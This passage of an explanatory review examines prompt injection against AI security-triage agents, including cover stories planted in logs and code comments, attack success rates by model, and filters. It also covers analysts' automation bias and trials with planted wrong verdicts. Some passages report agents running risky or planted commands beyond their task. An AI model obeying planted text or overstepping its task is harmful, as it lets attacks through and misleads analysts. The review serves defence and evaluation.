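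Liu and Gao also tested remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which may be chance. It worked better to have a separate call to the model check each note against the code, then give the audit a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On another set of new functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which may also be chance.

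A SOC could check cover stories in a similar way, for example by looking up a claimed maintenance job in the company's change calendar. The check would have to use a source that the attacker can't write to. This matters even for a cautious design such as AIDA. AIDA can dismiss an alert when it has positive evidence of a harmless cause, and a cover story is meant to look like that evidence. Apparently nobody has measured how many cover stories such a lookup would catch.

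### Why the rates differ so much

Other experiments with planted text in logs give very different figures. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 83.4% against three production models without added defences. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 16.1% over 2,250 runs, in which five open models summarised network logs under nine conditions. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models the same planted text and found rates from 0% to 86.2%.

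| Study | Model | Planted text | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | False authority | Attack classified as harmless | 68% |
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | Imitated formatting | Distorted summary | 96% |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | Fixed instructions | Attack closed because of the text | 0 of 7 |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | Cover stories with retries | Attack closed | 17% |
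| Shah | Llama 3.3 70B | Fake repair advice | Model ran the planted command | 86% |
| Shah | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fake repair advice | Model ran the planted command | 0% |

The choice of model explains much of the range. Shah's comparison is the clearest evidence, because all eight models received the same 32 pieces of planted text, five times each. The models acted as agents that were meant to diagnose faults in cloud systems and could run commands to fix them. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and GPT-4o in 53%. These were the three highest rates, and they came from the three oldest models. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the command in 9% of trials, more than the smaller Claude Sonnet, so a company's larger model isn't necessarily safer.

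A model that noticed the planted text could still run risky commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% it ran a risky command of its own. It ran no risky commands in the trials without planted text, so the text probably still influenced it.

The measured rate also depends on the task and on what counts as success. Karanjai and colleagues' average covers attempts to hide an attack, create a false alarm, extract information and take over the output, so it is not the rate at which attacks go unnoticed. Pandey and Bhujang's results range from 17% to 96% for the same model and the same kind of text, depending on whether the model classified or summarised. Canale tested only verdicts, so Gemini 4's resistance to fixed instructions is little evidence of how faithfully it would summarise the same logs.

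The attacks also differed in difficulty. GPT-4o-mini was given activity with plain signs of an attack, whereas Gemini 4 was given activity that could easily have been legitimate. A plausible excuse should work better on an ambiguous case, so the gap between GPT-4o-mini's 68% and Gemini 4's 17% probably understates how much harder the newer model would be to fool on the same cases.

Finally, an attacker who tests and rewrites the text can succeed where fixed text fails. Liu and Gao describe two studies of AI code review that fit this pattern. In one, by Thornton, planted comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. In the other, Alexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly refined the descriptions of code changes and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. A SOC that tests its model with a fixed list of famous injections will learn little about how the model handles an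 attacker who adapts the text.

### Filters and instructions not to act

In Shah's test, Microsoft's prompt-injection filter caught 1 of the 32 pieces of planted text and Google's caught none. An open-source filter caught 1 and wrongly flagged a harmless log. All three caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. The timestamps, service names and error messages apparently made the planted advice look like ordinary operational text.

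Karanjai and colleagues had more success by combining an input filter, a stricter prompt and checks on the output. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. The two studies' results may differ because they planted different kinds of text. A filter can recognise a typical injection but may miss advice to run a repair command, because such advice resembles what real logs contain.

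In Shah's experiment, when the prompt told the agents to report their findings without carrying out repairs, GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54% to 2%, and Llama's from 86% to 30%. But Shah counted only the commands that the models tried to run. A model that attempted none but repeated the attacker's false explanation in its report would have counted as safe, and in a SOC an analyst would then read that report.

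## Why analysts accept what an automated aid tells them

Most research on when people accept wrong advice from a machine comes from outside security. It began with flight simulators and later moved to hospitals, and much of it predates language models.

### Students in a flight simulator

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran experiments on automated aids for pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

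Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the monitor made even more errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

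Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The abstract of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, apparently on the same experiment, gives the impression that people without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true only of the events the monitor got wrong.

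The students relied on the monitor too much even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. People may follow a tool they only half trust because it saves them time or effort. Surveys of how much analysts trust a model are therefore a poor guide to how often they accept its mistakes.

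### Wrong advice to radiologists

Medical research is a useful comparison because it studies trained professionals rather than students pressing buttons. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on software that advises clinicians. Most studies found that such software improved performance overall, but it also introduced new errors. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the review found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time.

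That range may be too low for triage agents. A clinician who abandons a correct decision must have made it before seeing the advice, but an analyst who opens an alert and finds a verdict already there has no earlier decision to compare it with.

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

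| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy does not exactly measure how often they accepted wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could also reject the suggestion and choose another wrong category. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a real product, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. That rate makes the result more worrying, because the radiologists had many chances to notice that the system was unreliable and many followed it anyway.

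### What makes people stop checking

A good record is the most obvious reason to stop checking. The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists such a record within minutes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that more accurate aids increase automation bias. In the flight experiment, students who thought the monitor failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although the correlations were modest (from −0.28 to −0.44) and not all were statistically significant. (Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion from these figures, apparently by treating the estimated failure rate as a measure of reliability.)

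A tool can also seem more accurate than it is, because an analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict and sees no consequences will remember it as another correct one.

Rare failures make this worse. In the earlier example, one "harmless" verdict in 9,891 was wrong, so an analyst who rechecked 50 such verdicts a day would find a mistake about once in 200 working days. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias in medicine is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is equivalent to a "harmless" verdict in a SOC. But people can miss common failures too, since the radiologists received wrong advice on almost a third of the later mammograms.

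Workload matters because checking takes attention. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs at once tends to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling. Goddard and colleagues list workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the factors that affect automation bias, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds being at the end of a shift. An automated aid doesn't necessarily leave people with more attention for other work. The students in Skitka's experiment found the task just as difficult with the monitor as without it, and were no better at tracking the target with the joystick.

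People may also follow wrong advice because they never look at the evidence against it. Skitka tested this by giving 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each of the 18 versions stated how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 students also showed no overall preference. Skitka concludes that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to check the other evidence, rather than checked it and dismissed it.

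This conclusion goes slightly beyond the results, because the students read a scenario rather than using a joystick, and the gauges in it had percentages beside them, unlike real gauges. Lyell and colleagues describe another possibility, "looking but not seeing", in which people look at contradictory information without taking it in. If that happens in a SOC, a record that an analyst opened the logs is weak evidence that the analyst checked the aid's verdict.

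Shared responsibility could in principle help, because a second person might notice what the first one missed. Skitka tried this with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Across all conditions they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did not do significantly better. The second student had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, much as a senior analyst has other work besides reviewing a junior's tickets. (Reminders to verify each instruction did not help significantly either, although training about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission.)

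People may also leave responsibility to the machine. In the first experiment, students who said that the monitor let them offload responsibility tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they were asked about this after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

Unlike the monitor in the flight simulator, language models give fluent explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that readers can mistake polish for reliability, because models present invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an analyst who asks whether an alert is "just the printer rollout" may get a well-written answer that confirms the guess.

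There is less evidence for this last mechanism, the effect of fluent wording, than for the others. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when they used a language model that was wrong. The trial shows that people follow wrong advice from language models, but not that fluent wording is the reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong verdicts, as bare labels for one group and with persuasive paragraphs for the other.

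### When it makes sense not to check

Nobody can check everything, so accepting a verdict without checking it isn't always bias. Let p be the chance that the verdict is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the cost of letting the mistake through and c the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches four in five wrong verdicts. If one "harmless" verdict in 9,891 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if a missed attack does harm equivalent to more than about 2,060 hours of an analyst's time, or roughly a working year. A serious ransomware attack could easily exceed that, but malware that only shows unwanted adverts would not. Now suppose the alert concerns a server that holds customer records, and one in 100 "harmless" verdicts about that server is wrong. The threshold falls to about 21 hours. Skipping the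 check is much harder to defend in the second case, even though the analyst's behaviour is the same in both.

The analyst spends the ten minutes on a check today, while a missed attack harms the company, perhaps months later. If managers judge analysts by how many tickets they close, an analyst may have good reason to skip checks that the company would want done.

An attacker can exploit analysts' reliance on the tool even when that reliance is sensible on average, because a cover story makes the tool more likely to be wrong about the alerts that contain it. The analyst usually can't tell which alerts those are, and will probably judge the verdict by the tool's overall record.

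By this standard, the students in the flight experiment were sensible to use the monitor but biased in how they used it. If every mistake counts equally and their behaviour stayed the same, the monitor was worth having as long as it got fewer than about one event in five wrong, and it got 12 in 100 wrong. But the students followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though they could have checked them with a glance at gauges that were always right. Glancing took some attention away from the joystick, but probably not enough to justify that many mistakes.

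A tool can therefore improve a team's results and still cause errors the team would not have made without it. A SOC that compares only its overall accuracy before and after adopting a model may not notice these new errors.

### False alarms and ignored tools

People can also rely on an aid too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful aid "disuse". They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate. (They also described "abuse", in which managers automate work without enough regard for the people left to do the rest.)

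Few security alerts are real attacks, so even a model with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the model had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and most of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong. For half of them to be right at the same recall, that rate would have to fall to 0.09%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which operators start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. It cites earlier work finding that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are relatively infrequent.

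Analysts have complained about false alarms for years. A 2022 interview study of SOC analysts by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic is titled *99% False Positives*. Interviews are good evidence of how analysts regard their alarms, but not of how many real attacks they ignore. Some alarms are "false" only in a loose sense. A detection rule may correctly spot a port scan that turns out to be the company's own scheduled security test. A more accurate rule would still raise that alert, and the analyst would still learn that port scans are usually harmless.

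Misuse and disuse can both lead a SOC analyst to close the alert for a real attack. An analyst who expects every alert to be harmless will readily accept a wrong "harmless" verdict (misuse) and will also be inclined to reject a correct "malicious" one (disuse).

### Evidence from security operations

Tilbury and Flowerday brought this research together with work on SOCs in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (July 2024), a scoping review, which maps existing research. They searched four databases, which returned 699 results before they removed duplicates, and included 48 articles. Many of these describe tools for sorting or ranking alerts. The review's discussion of automation bias itself draws on the same psychology, including papers by Skitka, Mosier and Parasuraman. Tilbury and Flowerday reasonably warn that analysts may stop looking for evidence against a tool's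 output, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Humans and Automation*, add that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and not acting on critical alerts. They connect this with automation bias and complacency. This behaviour could equally be disuse, at least when a tool raised the alert correctly and the analyst ignored it. The distinction matters because more warnings might help an analyst who trusts a tool too much but would make things worse for one who has stopped reading them.

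Analysts may also dislike the arrangements that require the most checking. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred either to do the work entirely themselves or to automate it fully, and had little desire to share it with software. When a model drafts a verdict for a person to review, the work is shared. An analyst who would prefer full automation may treat the review as a formality, although the survey measured preferences, not behaviour.

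Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that research on trust in automation in security operations is still limited. A useful experiment would give analysts two intrusion-detection tools with the same overall accuracy, one that mostly misses attacks and one that mostly raises false alarms. The flight experiments suggest that users of the first would stop looking for attacks themselves. Users of the second might start to ignore its alerts, but might also keep checking the logs.

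### Analysts who were right but could not say why

An analyst needs some idea of the right verdict to reject a wrong one. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts understand alerts without AI. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six of its own recent cases. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to judge each case a true or false alarm and explain why. The SOC did not normally use AI in its workflow, and the researchers did not allow it in the exercise.

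| Case | Actual cause | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developers' permitted network traffic | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | Infected machine contacting its control server | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | Malicious PowerShell script | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but Moosmann and colleagues judged only 22 of the 57 explanations given with correct decisions to be valid (39%). (The case totals add up to 23, not 22, so there is a small counting error.) In case 2, some participants confirmed that the activity had simply felt normal to them.

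The 83% is less impressive than it looks because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The paper also scores case 4 as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm and says that the machine should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, only 54 decisions were correct, or 75%.

The analysts may have understood more than their written explanations showed, because they had about five minutes per case and someone in a hurry can understand an alert but explain it poorly. Also, two of the three researchers who graded the answers had helped to choose the cases. But time pressure doesn't explain all the poor results. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes, very confident, without checking details such as network addresses. Many participants complained of missing information that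 was in the logs or the inventory of company machines. The best three compared several fields and looked things up in the inventory, but neither experience nor confidence predicted who would do this.

Some of the weak explanations already relied on a tool. For the infected machine, a few analysts gave the alert's name as their reason or pasted in the SIEM's output. For the PowerShell script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious. That was true, but the same reason would apply to every alert the software raises, including the false ones.

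The vulnerability scan is the most useful case for judging how analysts would handle planted text. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, and eight gave a valid reason, drawing on the inventory and the scanner's unique identifier. An attacker who puts a scanner's name in a user agent is imitating this kind of alert. Analysts who look up the machine in the inventory have a good chance of noticing that it isn't the company's scanner, but those who close such alerts because they feel normal would probably close the attacker's too. A model's summary that mentions a scheduled test would only reinforce that feeling.

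A model's explanation might have helped in some of the other cases. Seven analysts correctly dismissed the Windows connection check without a valid reason, and many overlooked the web address that identified it. The model's explanation could have included the address, which the analysts could have verified in moments. But an analyst who only has a feeling that an alert is harmless is poorly prepared to notice when the model's explanation is wrong.

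## Experiments on analysts working with AI advice

The surest way to measure how often analysts accept wrong verdicts is to plant some. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, did this with Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which judges the suspicious emails that staff report. When the agent wrongly called an attack "not malicious", analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same kind of email without the agent. Most other experiments with security AI either relied on the model's own mistakes or measured only speed and average accuracy.

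### Twenty-five emails with two planted errors

Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to judge. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of these malicious and 82 harmless. For each email, the analysts had a folder with screenshots, the source code, a list of links and disarmed attachments. They chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not change an answer later. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

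| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Not shown |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Not shown |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Shown, with a short explanation |

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. For ten of the attacks, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and replaced the explanation with one that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He did the reverse for five harmless emails. Each analyst's queue contained one planted error of each kind, along with four attacks and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly.

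Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. These figures exactly matched the queue, where four of the five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts were right.

Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy. They scored four points for correctly identifying an attack and one point for correctly identifying a harmless email.

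### What analysts did with the wrong verdicts

The table shows the share of analysts' decisions that were wrong for each kind of email. The control group did not see the verdicts in the second column.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.37 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
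| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |

The agent helped when it was right, mostly by preventing false alarms. Based on these rates, the Aware group got about 83% of all its decisions right and the control group about 68%. As with the students in Skitka's flight simulator, average performance improved, but performance got worse when the aid was wrong.

Each analyst saw only one attack with a wrong verdict, so the 46% represents about 26 of 56 analysts and the 17% about 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

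29 ± 1.96 × √(46 × 54 / 56 + 17 × 83 / 52) ≈ 29 ± 17

or roughly 12 to 46 points. There is very probably a real effect, but its size is uncertain. At the lower end, the agent would cause one analyst in eight to miss an attack that the analyst would otherwise have caught. At the upper end, it would be nearly one in two.

The agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts did not significantly change how often analysts called the harmless email malicious. About 30 of 56 analysts in the Aware group did so, compared with 25 of 52 in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This may be true, but the interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 24 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with an effect of 20 points.

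A wrong "not malicious" verdict had an effect about 23 points larger than a wrong "malicious" one, but the interval, from about −2 to 49, includes zero. This calculation treats the two results as independent, although the same analysts produced both. Analysts probably resist false alarms better than false reassurance, but a larger trial is needed to confirm this.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Bono had told the analysts that one in five "malicious" verdicts was wrong, compared with one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts. A "malicious" verdict also gives the analyst something to look for, such as a link to a fake login page. If the link leads to the company's real website, the analyst has a reason to overrule the agent. A "not malicious" verdict doesn't point to anything specific, so an analyst could search for a long time without being sure that the email is safe.

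The emails themselves may also have contributed. The control group judged 48% of the harmless emails with planted errors to be malicious, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails. The emails with planted errors apparently looked suspicious to begin with, so a wrong verdict from the agent could mislead fewer analysts.

Bono also points out that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which suggests the analysts investigated instead of just agreeing. However, most of the Aware group's malicious emails came at the start of the queue, and people usually work more slowly when a task is new. The Aware group also spent 24% less time on harmless emails, though this could be due to chance. The times themselves appear to mix units, so only the percentages are usable.

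### How much of the gap came from the verdict

The Aware group saw the agent's verdicts, but it also received the emails in a different order from the control group. After five emails that were mostly attacks, it got 20 that were almost all harmless, with the wrongly cleared attack among them. Analysts might become less watchful during such a run even without seeing verdicts.

The Blind group's results could settle this, because that group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts. Bono uses the group to estimate how much of the productivity gain came from the order, but he does not report how often it missed the wrongly cleared attacks. The order alone is unlikely to have nearly tripled the miss rate in a session of 25 emails, but it may account for part of the 29-point difference.

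Differences in experience would account for only about one percentage point of the gap. The Aware group had fewer analysts with under a year's experience (11 of 56, against 16 of 52 in the control group), and these newer analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others. Bono suggests that junior analysts do better because they spend more of their working time on reported emails.

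It is harder to tell how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The agent had actually recognised all ten attacks, and most analysts could recognise them unaided. Emails that really fool the agent would probably be harder for people too, so both groups would miss more of them. But Bono made sure that nothing in the false explanations obviously conflicted with the emails. An agent making a real error may describe a sender or a link incorrectly, and an attentive analyst could notice.

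Bono's matching explanations make the trial a reasonable imitation of a successful cover story, in which the agent's account agrees with what the email pretends to be. But the verdict appeared on the main screen, while the explanation was in a separate text file in the folder, so analysts could follow the verdict without reading the explanation. Bono does not report how many opened the file, which makes the 46% weak evidence about how persuasive the explanations were.

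### Whether checking was worth it in the trial

Bono's scoring gave analysts a reason to rely on the agent. Consider the 20 emails it called "not malicious". An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without opening a folder would score 19 points. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 points on these emails:

0.54 × 4 points for the attack + 0.86 × 19 points for the harmless emails ≈ 18.5

Analysts earned slightly less by reading the emails than by ignoring them, and the time spent reading also reduced their pay. An analyst who accepted every verdict would have scored 35 out of 40 points over the whole queue. The Aware group averaged about 33 and the control group about 29.

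A missed attack usually costs a company far more than four false alarms, so a working SOC has more to gain from checking. Analysts there also don't normally know the agent's true error rate. The stated 95% may have encouraged the Aware group to trust the agent, but it was also a useful warning. Anyone who counted the 20 "not malicious" verdicts could work out that about one was probably wrong.

The results also suggest that the analysts had not simply stopped looking. Seeing "not malicious" made them less willing to call an email malicious, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The share of harmless emails they flagged was 14%, compared with 35% in the control group, and the share of attacks was 54%, compared with 83%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this willingness to raise an alarm from the ability to tell attacks and harmless emails apart. It measures the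 ability as

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the control group, d′ is about 1.3. For the Aware group, on emails the agent had cleared, it is about 1.2. If the analysts had ignored the emails and followed the verdicts, it would be zero. They seem to have distinguished the two kinds of email almost as well as before but wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the agent. These are averages, though, and could hide some analysts who accepted everything and others who checked everything.

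Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Microsoft's sales document *Security Copilot Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites randomised trials as evidence that its security agents are valuable. The abstract of Bono's paper says that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping "malicious" verdicts but does not mention the 29-point gap for other verdicts. The body reports the gap and uses it to argue for auto-closing. The trial's headline result, that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, rests on the assumption that the agent closes the emails it labels harmless. A company has little reason to exaggerate how often its product misleads analysts, so the 46% is probably more trustworthy than the productivity figures.

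### When the model made its own mistakes

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, planted no errors but recorded what people did when a chatbot was wrong. Their participants were not security analysts. In one task, 34 people judged three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In the other, 24 people with a background in computer science judged two records of network traffic alone and two with GPT-4. The researchers counted how often the advice changed an answer:

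| What the participant did | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The advice did more good than harm in both tasks. With GPT-4's help, participants caught 75% of the intrusions, compared with 59% when they worked alone. (They always worked alone first on this task, so practice may explain part of the gain.)

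Tariq and colleagues don't say how many participants with a right answer received wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted is unknown. About 13% of GPT-4's answers on network traffic (six or seven) were wrong, and participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one five times. On emails, about 12 of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and participants gave up a right answer only three times. People may therefore resist wrong advice better on a familiar task, but the evidence is weak because some participants asked several questions about the same item and others may have been wrong before they asked.

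Participants were also more likely to follow the chatbot when it gave a definite answer, such as a flat statement that an email was phishing. About half of its answers about emails were definite. The odds of a participant following a definite answer were about 4.8 times the odds for a hedged one (logistic regression coefficient 1.57). Participants ignored some hedged answers that were correct.

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports another experiment, in which users of language models "sometimes followed incorrect model suggestions" on harder tasks. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) describe the experiment in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*. They ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity, 11 without AI and 10 who could use any language model they liked. The tasks ranged from spotting phishing emails to matching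 defences with types of attack.

Students with a model did better on most of the easier tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly said that one legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of the students without a model. Results on the hardest tasks were mixed. In one question, the correct defence was sharing threat intelligence, but several students with a model chose a different one. Students with a model also often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against stealthy intrusions, where it helps very little.

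Pekaric and colleagues infer that the models gave poor guidance on these questions. They don't report what the models told each student, so the evidence doesn't establish Help Net Security's statement that users followed incorrect suggestions. The students might have ignored good advice, or answered without asking the models, as some did on other tasks.

The article also says that resilience, a person's ability to recover from stress, protected people from relying on the models too much. This is doubtful because, among the ten students with a model, the correlation between resilience and accuracy was 0.86 across all tasks but only 0.26 on the hard tasks, where wrong advice seemed most likely, and the lower figure could easily be chance. These students' resilience scores also had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, and a difference of a point or two is a weak basis for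 deciding which analysts can safely use AI.

Expertise may not protect people either. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does from its compiled code. When a language model confidently suggested a vulnerability that did not exist, experts frequently followed the lead. This kind of error, a false alarm, made no significant difference in Bono's trial. An expert who follows a false lead loses time but may still reject it before reaching a verdict.

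### Explanations and first impressions

If analysts follow confident wording, a better explanation might help them decide when to disagree. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind:

| Explanation beside the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time | Changed their first judgment |
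|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

Written reasons, the kind of explanation most triage agents produce, were the fastest to use, but Rajhans observed that less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants made better decisions when they could see what would have changed the recommendation. For example, an explanation might say that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats, and the analyst can check whether the address is on that list.

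The study is small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats its recommendations as preliminary. It doesn't report how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or what share of those participants accepted. Higher overall accuracy could therefore mean that participants caught more of the AI's errors, or only that they accepted more of its correct advice. Rajhans calls the changes of mind in the last row "justified", but the study counted any change after reading an explanation, including a change from right to wrong.

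*Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 about explanations in SOCs. Participants said they would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that analysts could find it hard to reject a wrong verdict with a well-supported explanation.

Malamas and Koutras simulated a SOC in which an AI tool recommended how to handle a series of alerts, and they made some of the recommendations deliberately misleading. Participants who saw the tool succeed early often came to accept its advice almost automatically and made decisions faster. Those who noticed an early mistake kept checking and overruling the tool, even after it had become more accurate. Assertive wording persuaded some previously sceptical participants.

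This would be an important result because it implies that an analyst's first week with a tool could affect how carefully they check it for months afterwards. But Malamas and Koutras do not say how many participants followed each pattern. They also report that everyone received the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met an early error. Perhaps only some noticed it, in which case the persistent sceptics may have been more careful from the start. Randomly assigning participants to see either an early or a late error would separate the two explanations.

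### Trials of speed and average accuracy

The larger trials of security AI before Bono's did not test wrong advice at all. Microsoft ran an early one between October 2023 and January 2024, which Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, describe. In 2025, the industry body Cloud Security Alliance tested an agent made by Dropzone AI, with results in Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The experiments compare as follows:

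| Study | Participants | Planted wrong advice | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | Yes | Errors after right and wrong verdicts, time |
| Malamas and Koutras | People used to technical systems, some of them analysts | Yes | Acceptance and overruling over time |
| Tariq and colleagues | 58 non-experts | No | Accuracy, and reactions to the model's own errors |
| Pekaric and colleagues | 21 students | No | Accuracy |
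| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | None reported | Accuracy, time, changes of mind |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals, 149 novices | No | Accuracy, time, content of summaries |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people in security roles | No | Accuracy, time, completeness |

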